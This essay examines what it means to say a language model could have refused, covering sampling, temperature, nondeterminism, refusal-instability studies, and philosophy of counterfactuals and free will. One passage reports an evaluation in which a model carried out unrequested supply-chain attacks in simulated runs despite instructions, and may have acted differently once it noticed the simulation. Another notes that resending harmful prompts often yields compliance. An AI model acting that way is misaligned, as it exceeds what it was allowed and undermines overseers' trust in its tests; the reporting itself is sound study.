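# What it means to say that a language model could have refused

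## The claim and how a language model produces a reply

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given some words, it computes how likely each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT work this way. When a chatbot writes something it arguably should not have, people often say "the model could have refused". This can mean several different things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

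In an invented example, a user asks a model for an employment reference for a job the user never held (prompt A). The model can write the letter, refuse, or ask a question first. Prompt B is the same request but adds that a landlord will rely on the letter. The chances of the three replies are as follows.

| | Comply | Refuse | Ask a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Prompt B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

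In fact the user sent prompt A, and the model wrote the letter. (The figure for asking a question is probably generous. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, report that current models tend to avoid clarifying questions.)

Whether the model could have refused matters partly because people judge conduct by its alternatives. *Counterfactuals in Minds and Machines* (Tsirtsis, Gerstenberg and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) cites the finding that people hold a doctor more responsible for a harmful prescription when a better option was available. A program's alternatives depend on how it produces a reply.

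### From prompt to reply

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and produce them one at a time. A model's vocabulary, the full list of tokens it can use, typically has between 50,000 and 200,000 entries (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*).

The prompt is all the text that the model has as input before it replies, which is usually much more than the user's message. It includes the earlier turns of the conversation and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a chatbot's operator puts before whatever the user types. The system prompt for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 is 1,700 words long, according to Jurafsky and Martin, and includes the statement that Claude does not provide information that could help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Prompt A is therefore the request for the reference together with all the other text in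 the input, so two people who type the same request into different products send different prompts.

From there the reply comes about in a loop:

1. The program joins the prompt and whatever it has so far written of the reply into one sequence of tokens.
2. The neural network, in effect a very large formula whose numbers come from training, computes a score for every token in the vocabulary.
3. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
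4. The sampler, a separate and much simpler procedure, picks one token at random according to those probabilities.
5. The program adds that token to the sequence and goes back to step 1. It stops when the sampler picks a special token that marks the end, or when the reply reaches a length limit.

Chance enters only at step 4. Sending a prompt does not change the numbers inside the network, so in principle the same sequence of tokens always yields the same probabilities. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), a paper on copyright, describes the model as outputting a probability distribution, not the next token itself. In that usage, the network neither complied with prompt A nor refused it. It gave refusal a probability of 0.2, and the sampler then made the random selection. In ordinary usage, "the model" means the network, the sampler and their settings together, which is the sensible meaning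 when asking what reply could have come out.

The best known of those settings is temperature, which makes the sampling more or less concentrated on the likeliest tokens. The program divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax. With scores z and temperature τ, the probability of token i is

p(i) = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ).

Jurafsky and Martin give an example in which the text so far is "So long and thanks for" and the next word has only four candidates, with scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". At temperature 1 these scores become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises it to 0.95. At 10 the four probabilities are nearly equal. The formula is undefined at zero, but by convention a temperature of zero means always taking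 the most likely token. Engineers call this greedy decoding. It involves no chance, so the same prompt and the same probabilities give the same text. That text tends to be dull and repetitive, which is why most chatbots sample instead. Barolo notes that some models, including GPT-5, no longer let users set the temperature.

Samplers often apply a cut-off as well. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up a share p of the probability. If a refusal would have to open with a token that falls below the cut-off, that refusal cannot occur, even though the network assigned the token a probability above zero.

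The probabilities for prompt A can be laid end to end on a line from 0 to 1, with compliance from 0 to 0.6, refusal from 0.6 to 0.8, and a question from 0.8 to 1. The sampler draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks the option whose stretch contains it. A draw of 0.71 would have meant a refusal. The numbers are pseudo-random, meaning that a formula generates them from a starting number, the seed. Running the program again with the same prompt, settings and seed produces the same draws and the same letter. A new seed changes the draws and may change the reply.

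The example treats the whole reply as one pick among three. A real model makes hundreds of picks, one for each token, and each pick changes the probabilities for the next. The simplification loses little, because *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment, points out that picking token by token amounts to drawing from the exact distribution over whole sequences. The probability of a complete reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. The chance of refusal is the sum of these products over every reply that counts as a refusal. It is therefore accurate to say that prompt A has a 0.2 chance of refusal.

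Treating a reply as a single pick leaves out that the model produces it one token at a time. Suppose the letter always opens with "Dear" (probability 0.6) and the other replies open with "I" (0.4), followed by "can't" or "need" with equal chances. The probabilities are then the same as before: 0.6 for the letter, 0.2 for a refusal ("I can't write this") and 0.2 for a question ("I need to know more"). Temperature acts on tokens, so halving it lowers the chance of opening with "I" to about 0.31 and leaves the even split after it unchanged. The chance of refusal falls to about 0.15, whereas it would fall to about 0.09 if temperature acted on whole replies. So nobody can work out the effect of a changed setting from the three whole-reply probabilities alone. Once the model has produced "Dear", the likely continuations are those of a letter, and a refusal that was quite possible one token earlier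 may have become very improbable.

### Refusal as a trained kind of reply

This loop has no separate step for refusing. A refusal is a string of tokens like any other reply, and it counts as a refusal because it declines the request according to some stated rule or judge. The rule needs to be stated because reasonable judges could disagree about some replies. For example, a model might write the letter after a paragraph on why fraud is wrong, or it might write a reference that mentions only jobs the user really held.

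Models refuse because of how developers train them. In the first stage, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in enormous quantities of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model does little but continue text, and Barolo explains that it continues an instruction like any other text. Developers then train it on instructions with suitable responses, and after that on pairs of replies in which a person or another model has marked one as better. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the question is how to embezzle money. The preferred reply says that embezzling is a felony and the assistant can't help, while the rejected one starts with fake expense reports. Training on many such pairs makes replies like the preferred ones more probable.

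Training only makes refusals more probable. It does not give the network a list of forbidden requests. The learned tendency to refuse extends to requests that resemble the training cases, sometimes wrongly. Barolo lists the refusal of legitimate scholarly questions on sensitive topics among the side effects. A request that only partly resembles the training cases, as the one for a false reference may, can have a refusal probability of 0.2.

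Chatbots may also contain filters, separate from the model, that block harmful replies. If a filter had blocked the letter, the user would have seen a refusal even though the model had complied.

### What "would have" means

A counterfactual is a statement about what would or might have happened if something had been different. An example is "If the user had mentioned the landlord, the model would have refused." Reading the actual exchange cannot show whether this is true, because the user did not mention the landlord in it.

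Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the most popular philosophical account of such statements in the late 1960s and early 1970s. On this account, "If A had been true, B would have been true" is true when B holds in all the closest possible worlds where A holds. A possible world is a complete way things might have gone, and one is closer than another if it departs less from what actually happened. Kment, in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, calls this the received view, though he disputes the usual account of what makes a world close.

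It seems true that this match would have lit if I had struck it, and also that it would not have lit if I had struck it in a room without oxygen. The restriction to the closest situations allows both statements to be true, because the closest situations in which I strike the match are ones with air in the room. Likewise, the model might have refused if the user had mentioned the landlord, yet have complied if the user had mentioned the landlord under a system prompt that required a letter for every customer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) also describes a rival family of theories, in which a counterfactual covers every situation that is relevant in the conversation. On these theories, both match statements can be true because the relevant situations change between them. The dispute is still open, but both sides agree that context matters.

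Which possible situation counts as closest to the actual one depends on what we hold fixed, and the wording of a conditional doesn't settle that. W. V. Quine's example is whether Caesar, had he been in charge in the Korean War, would have used the atom bomb or catapults. The answer is the bomb if we are discussing his ruthlessness, but catapults if we are discussing his weapons. We also can't hold every fact fixed when we ask whether an unstruck match would have lit if struck, because one of those facts is that it never lit.

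Lewis first proposed overall similarity as the measure. Kit Fine objected with a case in which President Nixon has a button that launches nuclear missiles and never presses it. If he had pressed it, there would surely have been a nuclear war. But a world in which he presses it and a short circuit stops the launch looks far more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis replied by giving heavy weight to breaches of the laws of nature and little or no weight to merely approximate similarity in later events. This handles the Nixon case but works less well for random events. If you decline to bet on heads and the coin comes up heads, a friend might say that you would have won if you had bet. Most people agree with the friend, so they hold the result of a random event fixed while changing something else. Lewis admitted that he did not know what to make of such cases.

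The sampler's draw is a random event of this kind. Someone who asks what the model would have done with prompt B can keep the original draw or allow a new one, and the answers may differ. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) build a formal causal model of the sampler so that they can keep the original draw, in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*.

"Might" is weaker than "would". On Lewis's view, "the model might have refused" means that it is false that the model would not have refused, so a single refusal among the closest situations is enough to make it true. Not everyone accepts this equivalence, but it fits prompt B with a fresh draw. When the chance of refusal is 0.5, it is easy to accept that the model might have refused, but not that it would have.

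### Four readings

"The model could have refused" has no if-clause, so the speaker leaves open what may differ from the actual case and what must stay the same. There are at least four ways to specify this.

- On the chance reading, the same model with the same settings and the same prompt had a probability of refusing that was above zero.
- On the deterministic reading, refusal was an option open to the program even though its prompt, settings and seed together fixed the reply.
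- On the different-prompt reading, the model would have refused, or might have, if the prompt had differed in some particular way.
- On the ability reading, refusing such requests is something the model can do across a range of situations, whether or not it does so in this one.

If the operator sets the temperature to zero, "the model could have refused" is false on the chance reading but true on the different-prompt reading. In the example, where the program makes a single pick among three replies, it now always picks the most likely one. For prompt A that is the letter, at 0.6, so rerunning the prompt always produces the letter. For prompt B the most likely reply is a refusal, at 0.5, so the model would certainly have refused if the user had mentioned the landlord.

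## The chance of refusal on the same prompt

On the chance reading, "the model could have refused" means that just before the sampler's first draw, refusal had a probability above zero, given the same model, settings and prompt. With prompt A that probability was 0.2, so the claim is true. The letter the user received is hardly evidence against it, since something with a probability of 0.2 doesn't happen four times out of five.

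The timing matters because the chance changes while the model writes. In the version of the example where the letter opens with "Dear" and the other replies open with "I", the chance of refusal is 0.2 at the start. It rises to 0.5 if the first token is "I" and drops to zero if it is "Dear". Someone who looks at the finished letter and asks whether the model could have refused normally means the chance at the start. (The seed fixes the draws in advance, and whether that leaves anything really open is a separate question. The chance reading needs only the probabilities.)

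### Why the claim needs a threshold

Softmax applies the exponential function to each score, which always gives a positive result, so every token gets some probability. Under plain sampling, so does every string of tokens. A user who asks for a pancake recipe has some chance of getting "I can't write this" in reply. Computers round extremely small numbers to zero, but the resulting exceptions don't matter in practice. "The model could have refused" is therefore true of nearly every reply that comes from plain sampling, as is "the model could have answered in Latin". Because the claim holds equally for the false reference and the pancake recipe, it tells us little about either.

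We could set a minimum chance of refusal for saying that a model could have refused, but nothing about language models determines what that minimum should be. At 0.01, prompt A would qualify and the recipe presumably would not, while at 0.25 prompt A would fail too.

A sensible threshold depends on why someone is asking. A single user can ignore a one-in-a-million chance of a particular reply. A company that answers ten million such requests should expect about ten of those replies, which may be too many if they are harmful. It is usually better to report the number, as in "the chance of refusal was 0.2", than to argue over the word "could", because readers can then apply their own threshold.

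### What the settings do to the chance

The chance of refusal depends on the model's settings. Dividing the scores by the temperature has the same effect as raising each probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescaling so they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, that power is 2. The probabilities for prompt A (0.6, 0.2 and 0.2) become 0.36, 0.04 and 0.04 before rescaling, so the chance of refusal is 0.04 divided by 0.44, or about 0.09. The same calculation gives the other figures below, again treating each reply as a single pick.

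| Temperature | Chance of refusal, prompt A | Chance of refusal, prompt B | At least one refusal in ten reruns of prompt A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.96 |

The last column gives the chance of at least one refusal in ten reruns. At temperature 1, the chance of no refusals is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 0.11, so the chance of at least one is about 0.89. About one tester in nine would therefore see ten letters in a row and might wrongly conclude that the model never refuses this request.

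Raising the temperature makes refusal more likely for prompt A and less likely for prompt B. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities, so unlikely replies become more likely and the most likely reply becomes less likely. Whether it makes a model refuse more therefore depends on the prompt.

Top-p sampling can reduce the chance of refusal to zero. With top-p at 0.5, the sampler keeps only the letter for prompt A, because the letter's probability of 0.6 already exceeds 0.5, and it discards the refusal and the question. At 0.95 it keeps all three. The cut-off is in effect a threshold, but engineers choose it to keep the text fluent, and it has no particular connection with what anyone means by "could".

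The network is the same in all these cases, so an operator can make "the model could have refused" true or false by changing one setting. With a threshold of 0.1, even lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 is enough. Users of a chatbot usually can't see its settings, so they can rarely tell whether the claim is true on this reading.

### How often real models go both ways

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a model treats the same request differently when it is repeated. He gave 876 harmful prompts from two standard test collections to four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 replies. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

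Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label over the 20 replies. Those figures combine replies generated at different temperatures, whereas the chance reading holds the settings fixed. The share of prompts whose label changed between seeds at a single temperature is more relevant.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
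| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

If the label changes between seeds, both kinds of reply had a real chance. Getting the same label on all five seeds shows much less, because five draws will often miss a kind of reply that has a 0.1 chance.

The variation depended heavily on the subject. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label. By that standard, 89.3% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material were unstable, and none of the 15 about self-harm were, though he sorted the prompts by keyword and the self-harm group was small. One request for a copyrighted passage drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones. If a user had received one of the full answers, it would have been reasonable to say that the model could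 have refused. For the self-harm requests, the claim that the model could have complied has little support beyond the fact that softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero.

On average across the four models, 24.9% of prompts changed label, but some of these changes were between refusal and a hedged, partial answer, not between refusal and compliance. Whether a partial answer counts as a refusal is a matter of definition. The figure falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance, and to 11.4% if they count as refusals. The 17.8% figure fits the question here best, because it is based on separating replies that plainly decline from all others.

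The judge is another source of error. A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled the replies of two of the four models and agreed with Claude 89.1% of the time. Most replies were refusals, so two judges assigning labels at random in the same proportions would agree about 71% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62. When Larsen kept only the replies on which both judges agreed, the share of prompts with changing labels fell from 26.8% to 17.5%, which is still a lot. The filter may also have removed some genuine variation in borderline replies.

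Larsen also looked at the reverse claim, that a model which refused could have complied. In 454 combinations of model and prompt, at least one of the 20 replies complied fully. For the median combination in this group, a user who kept resending the prompt could expect full compliance by the second attempt. The group mostly excludes combinations in which compliance was much rarer than one in 20, so these figures describe combinations in which models comply relatively often, not the typical harmful request.

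The four models are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts). Larsen ran them without a system prompt or any top-p or top-k cut-off, which is not how companies deploy chatbots. His results show that a substantial chance of either reply is common in models of this kind, but they don't show how common it is in the largest commercial models.

### Newer models

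In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including more recent ones such as Qwen3.8-27B and three versions of Gemma 4, though the largest still has only 27 billion parameters. They collected each model's replies to 2,650 prompts under greedy decoding and picked out the prompts it refused. They then ran those prompts ten times each at higher temperatures, and three judge models voted on whether the new replies were still refusals.

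At temperature 2.0, on average 91.9% of the replies were still coherent refusals. The figure ranged from 84%, for Qwen3.8-27B on one of the three prompt collections, to about 98%. But for between 14.5% and 38% of the prompts that a model refused under greedy decoding, depending on the model, at least one of ten replies was coherent and not a refusal.

These two sets of figures suggest that the risk is uneven. If every prompt had the same 8% chance of losing its refusal, about 57% of prompts would lose it at least once in ten tries. The real share is well below that, probably because a minority of prompts account for most of the losses. (Part of the gap has a duller explanation: incoherent text counts as a lost refusal in the first measure but not as a coherent non-refusal in the second.)

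Few people run a chatbot at temperature 2.0, and at 1.0 Llama 3.1 8B kept between 98.5% and 99.7% of its greedy refusals, depending on the collection. Larsen found that almost a quarter of prompts changed label for the same model at that temperature, but the two studies measured change differently. Larsen counted prompts with any change among five replies, used three labels, and sampled without discarding unlikely tokens. Howard and colleagues counted individual replies, used two labels, and discarded unlikely tokens. Both results can be right, because a model can keep nearly all its refusals on the prompts it tends to refuse and still vary on the borderline ones.

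The paper also gives some evidence of where in a reply the outcome is decided. Refusals tend to start in the same way. Of 91 refusals that Qwen2.5-7B gave to one set of harmful prompts under greedy decoding, 87 began "I'm sorry, but I". A simple classifier that used the network's internal state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, could predict almost perfectly whether the greedy reply would be a refusal. When the model was sampled at temperature 2.0 on prompts it had refused under greedy decoding, 43% of the samples departed from the greedy opening within four tokens, and about half of those no longer matched any known refusal opening. So much of the chance in the outcome seems to come from a few early draws, such as the choice between "Dear" and "I" in the example.

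Howard and colleagues designed a method to protect refusals from this kind of luck. The model first begins a reply by greedy decoding. If the opening matches a list of known refusals and continues to match, the program returns the greedy reply. Otherwise it discards the opening and samples from the original prompt as usual. This raised the share of preserved refusals at temperature 2.0 from 91.9% to 98.3%. In the example, the method would raise the chance of refusal on prompt B from 0.5 to near certainty, because refusal is the most likely reply. It would leave the chance on prompt A at 0.2, because the model usually grants that request and its greedy reply is the letter.

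For the largest models, the best recent figures measure how often they take harmful actions that nobody requested, which is slightly different from how often they refuse. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of OpenAI's models by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). GPT-6 Astra took the most severe kind of action in 29% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the first two figures as 29.2% and 6.3%. The actions harmed no one because the outside world was simulated. AISI had also switched off safeguards that would probably have blocked much of this behaviour.

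Astra's runs ended badly 29.2% of the time overall, across dozens of scenarios with five runs of each. This doesn't show that Astra had a 0.71 chance of holding back on any given occasion. Every scenario could have had a 0.29 chance of ending badly, or some scenarios could have always ended badly and the rest never. Only in the first case could we say of each bad run that it might well have gone otherwise by chance alone.

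AISI ran ten scenarios five times each, having picked them because they often produced the behaviour. Astra acted against outside targets in 26 of the 50 runs. Since 26 isn't a multiple of five, there must be at least one scenario in which Astra did this in some runs but not in others. These runs weren't quite repeats of the same prompt, though, because a second model played the environment and may have responded differently each time.

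Some runs ended without the most severe action because the model got stuck at an earlier stage and used up its allotted steps, not because it showed restraint. Souly and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds. They also warn that Astra may have behaved differently after noticing that its surroundings were simulated, so the chance in a real setting could be higher or lower.

### Why temperature zero still varies

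On the chance reading, "the model could have refused" should be false whenever the model complied at temperature zero. But identical requests often produce different text even at that setting. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, measured the effect and traced its cause. The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

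All 1,000 replies were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and the other eight in "New York City". Once two replies differ by a token, the network is continuing two different texts, so the replies can differ more as they go on.

The cause starts with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. If a program adds 0.1 to an enormous number and then subtracts the enormous number, the 0.1 is lost and the answer is 0, but if it subtracts the enormous number from itself before adding 0.1, the answer is 0.1. A network adds many numbers to produce each token's score, and adding them in a different order can change the score's last digits. This usually doesn't affect which token scores highest, but it can when two tokens are almost tied.

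Thinking Machines found that the order of the additions varies because the server's workload varies. A server handles requests from many users together, in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. To run faster, the routines that do the arithmetic split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. So one user's reply can depend on how many other people are using the service at the time, even though none of their text enters it. Engineers commonly blame the varying order on parts of a graphics chip running at once and finishing unpredictably, but the server's calculations repeat exactly when it is given exactly the same set of requests.

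Thinking Machines then rewrote the routines so that the order of addition for each request stays the same whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 replies were identical. The new routines are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds with an improved version of them, compared with 26 seconds normally. An operator can therefore make replies at temperature zero fully repeatable, but the slowdown is a reason not to.

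Most of this variation is in wording. In Larsen's study, Qwen 2.5 7B gave identical replies for all five seeds at temperature zero on 17.6% of prompts, but its label changed on only 9.2%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 73.4% and 5.1%. At least nine of Qwen's 81 label changes came from the judge, Claude, which gave mixed labels to nine prompts where Qwen's five replies were identical.

For prompt A, the letter leads the refusal by 0.6 to 0.2, and rounding differences are far too small to close that gap, so at temperature zero the model could not have refused on the chance reading. When the first tokens of compliance and refusal are nearly tied, however, the number of other users online might determine which reply the model gives. On such a request, refusal had some chance if "the same settings" means only the prompt, the model and the temperature, but none if it also includes the size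 of the batch.

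## Determinism and doing otherwise

Suppose an operator removes every source of variation by fixing the weights (the numbers set by training), the prompt, the settings, the seed and the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which can change replies even at temperature zero if it varies. Prompt A then produces the letter every time. On the deterministic reading, refusal was still an option open to the program, although it could produce only one reply.

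Philosophers have long argued about the same question for people. Determinism is the thesis that at any instant only one future is physically possible. Incompatibilists think determinism would rule out free will. Compatibilists disagree, and many of them think people in a deterministic world could still have acted otherwise. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) cites a survey in which almost 60% of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists.

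### The consequence argument

Peter van Inwagen published the best-known argument for incompatibilism in 1975. If determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and events in the remote past. What happened before we were born is not up to us, and neither are the laws, so what follows from them is not up to us either. Here is a version for the model:

1. The weights, prompt, settings and seed, together with the way the hardware does arithmetic, guarantee that the reply is the letter.
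2. So if the model had refused, at least one of those things would have been different.
3. So if the model was able to refuse, it was able to make at least one of them different.
4. The model was not able to change its weights, prompt, settings or seed, which were all in place before it produced a token.
5. The model was not able to change how the hardware does arithmetic.
6. Therefore the model was not able to refuse.

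The first premise is true by assumption, and few people would deny the fourth or fifth. The third is the weak point. David Lewis replied to van Inwagen in 1981 that a person may be able to do something that would have required a small breach of the laws of nature, without being able to break those laws. Similarly, if the model had refused, perhaps the seed would have been different, but the refusal would not have changed it. Lewis could therefore accept the second premise and reject the third. Whether that is convincing depends on what "able" means, which is what the two sides disagree about.

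The step from premises 4 and 5 to the conclusion assumes that being powerless over each of two facts means being powerless over the pair. Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that this isn't always true. Suppose nobody tosses a coin, so it doesn't land heads and it doesn't land tails. Nobody could have made sure that it landed heads, or that it landed tails, but anybody could have made it land one way or the other by tossing it. Van Inwagen later revised his argument. The flaw does little to show that the model could have refused, because the model had no available action comparable to tossing the coin.

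If physics is deterministic, the same argument applies to the human user who asked for the letter, with the state of the universe long ago in place of the weights and the seed.

Real randomness wouldn't help much either. If the sampler took its numbers from radioactive decay, the first premise would be false and the same inputs could have led to a refusal. But the decay, rather than anything in the network, would have made the difference between refusing and complying. The Philosophical Disquisitions blog post *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism? (Part 2)* (2010) makes this point about people. If two outcomes remain possible when someone's psychology stays exactly the same, whatever selects between them has no bearing on that person's responsibility.

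### Impossible if-clauses

The argument is stronger for a program than for a person. With everything held fixed, the model is a mathematical function that takes an input and returns a text, so it is a mathematical fact, like 7 + 5 = 12, that it returns the letter for this input. The laws of nature could conceivably have been different, so we can at least describe a world with the same past in which a person acts otherwise. But there is no possible world in which the same function returns a different text for the same input.

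The if-clause "if this very computation had returned a refusal" is therefore impossible. On Stalnaker and Lewis's account, a counterfactual with an impossible if-clause is true whatever its second half is, because there are no closest worlds to check. It would be true that if this computation had returned a refusal, the user would have had no letter, and also true that the user would have had two letters.

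The physical machine could have done something else. A stray particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory, and the computer might then print a refusal. But it would have failed to carry out the computation, so the same computation would not have returned a different result.

Decision theorists call such statements logical counterfactuals, and some of their theories depend on their being meaningful. Suppose two servers run the same deterministic model on the same prompt. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by its effects, and a refusal on one server wouldn't change the letter on the other. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, evaluates the possible outputs of the function that both servers compute, so if one server refuses, the other does too. This requires supposing that a function returns something it doesn't return while the rest of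 mathematics stays the same, and there is no generally accepted way to do that.

Another approach treats the output as unknown until the calculation finishes. Until then, we can give each possible result a probability, just as we can be unsure about the millionth digit of pi. This may be enough for a future choice, but it doesn't help with the letter, because we already know the result.

### Replacing the output

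The main replies to these arguments define "could" so that a deterministic program can have alternatives. Three systems bring out how the definitions differ:

- a chess engine that searches through the legal moves, scores the positions they lead to, and plays the best one;
- a model that receives prompt A and starts the letter at once;
- a model that receives prompt A, writes that it could refuse because an employer might rely on a false letter, and then writes the letter anyway.

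In 1969 John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, and Patrick Hayes defined "can" for an automaton, a machine whose current state and inputs determine what it does next. The automaton is one part of a larger system. To find out what it can do, we replace its outputs with other signals and leave the rest of the system as it is. The automaton can bring about a result if some sequence of these signals would do so.

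To apply this to prompt A, we disconnect the model from the chat program and send "I can't write this" in place of its output. The chat program displays the sentence and the user gets no letter, so the model could have refused. We are supposing only that a different text reached the chat program, which is possible even though the same computation could not have had a different result. The model could not have refused if the operator's software discards everything except text that fits a letter template, because then nothing the model sends will put a refusal on the screen.

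The chess engine can castle whenever the rules allow it. A post on the blog Computational Complexity (2005) interprets "could" similarly, so that a chess computer could make any legal move. Both language models could have refused, since nothing outside them prevented it.

This definition is too broad for most purposes, because it ignores what is inside the automaton. Some sequence of tokens is a correct proof of a theorem that nobody has proved, so any model that can output enough tokens "can" prove it. A model whose training had removed every tendency to refuse also counts as able to refuse. McCarthy and Hayes's "can" is useful for finding out whether something outside the model blocked a refusal, but not for learning much about the model itself.

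### Computing the options

In *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, McCarthy (2005) bases free will on a program's internal process. He proposes that a system has a simple kind of free will if it first computes its available actions and their consequences, then picks the action whose consequences it prefers. Both stages can be deterministic.

In his notation, Result(a, s) is the situation that follows if the actor takes action a in situation s. With two actions, the rule for choosing is

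Choose(a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if the actor prefers Result(a₁, s) to Result(a₂, s), and a₂ otherwise.

McCarthy's example is greedy John, who will have $2 million if he takes the first action and $1 million if he takes the second. John prefers more money, so he takes the first. The function Result gives the outcome of each action but leaves open which one occurs. Adding John's rule for choosing determines which action he takes. So a deterministic process uses a theory with several possible futures to arrive at the one that happens.

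By this standard the chess engine has options, because it compares the consequences of different moves. A program that reacts directly to a situation has no options, even if it behaves exactly the same way. A program can play tic-tac-toe this way by looking up every move in a table, because the game has so few positions. Ken Thompson built chess programs that did the same for endgames with five or fewer pieces. According to McCarthy, such programs don't have free will, because they never consider an alternative.

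The model that answers at once looks more like the table. It computes a score for every token, including the "I" that could have opened a refusal, but that score doesn't predict what would happen if the model refused. Still, the network might represent the consequences of both replies before it produces the first token, and the letter alone can't show whether it does. McCarthy discusses a similar uncertainty about frogs. He assumed that a frog facing two flies simply reacts, but he would have changed his mind if the part of its brain that registers taste became active for each fly in turn and the frog then chose consistently according to taste. Researchers could look for something comparable inside a network.

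He also suggested a behavioural test for apes. An ape pulls a lever that sends a prize bouncing past six baffles, towards either the ape or a rival. Each baffle has two settings, so there are 64 combinations. If the ape trains on 32 of them and then succeeds on the other 32 without more trial and error, it is probably predicting the prize's path. An equivalent test for a language model would use unfamiliar requests whose harm the model could recognise only by working out what would follow.

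The model that writes out its options seems to qualify, since its text mentions both an alternative and a consequence and is part of the input for every later token. But it qualifies only if the comparison helps to decide the reply. If the model would have written the letter whatever came before, the passage about refusing made no difference. Decision-makers also often discard actions with obviously bad consequences before comparing the rest, and McCarthy counts only the remaining actions as things they can do. A model that mentioned refusal only to dismiss it might therefore not have had it as an option.

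An incompatibilist will object that the alternatives exist only in the program's calculation. A driver's map may show two roads when a landslide has closed one. Similarly, the chess engine's search includes castling, but given its position and scoring rule it was never going to castle. McCarthy doesn't really try to refute this. He lets readers call what the program has "imitation free will" if their philosophy forbids calling it real free will, and his aim is to describe a mechanism that useful robots will need. We can still use his account to determine whether a refusal played any part in how the model arrived at its reply.

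### Judging by nearby games

Christopher Taylor and Daniel Dennett (2010) think it is a mistake to hold everything fixed when asking whether someone could have done otherwise. In *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, they discuss a case from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who misses a short putt and insists that he could have holed it with conditions exactly as they were. They interpret "Austin could have holed the putt" as the claim that he holes it in at least one world within some set of possible worlds. The set has to be fairly narrow, because if it includes worlds where Austin has had years of lessons, the claim is true even if he is a hopeless golfer. But they see no good reason to limit it to worlds identical to ours just before the putt.

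Austin himself added that "further experiments" might confirm his belief. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that this makes sense only if cases with slightly different conditions count as evidence, because no later putt takes place under exactly the same conditions.

Taylor and Dennett's main illustration is a computer on which two chess programs play each other repeatedly. The games vary because the programs use pseudo-random numbers, but Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?* quotes them explaining that if someone restarts the computer from the same state, exactly the same series of games follows. Suppose one program loses a game in which castling would have saved it. An exact replay can't show whether it could have castled, because it will fail to castle every time, whether or not its code contains a routine for castling. We learn more from similar games. If the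 program often castles in positions like this one, and a slightly different pseudo-random number would have led it to do so here, then it could have castled. If it has no routine for castling, it could not have.

For the language model, the natural nearby cases are runs of prompt A with other seeds. About a fifth of those runs end in refusal, so the model could have refused. This is the same chance reading, applied to a program whose every run is deterministic. It also gives a reason not to care whether the sampler uses a formula or radioactive decay, because the refusal rate over many runs will be about 0.2 either way.

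What counts as nearby isn't obvious, though. Seeds 41 and 42 are consecutive numbers, but they normally produce unrelated draws. If we measure closeness by the draw instead, whether a refusal was nearby depends on where the actual draw fell. Refusal begins at 0.6, so a draw of 0.59 would have had to change only slightly to produce a refusal, while a draw of 0.05 would have had to change a lot. At temperature zero, changing the seed makes no difference, so the nearby cases have to be slightly different prompts.

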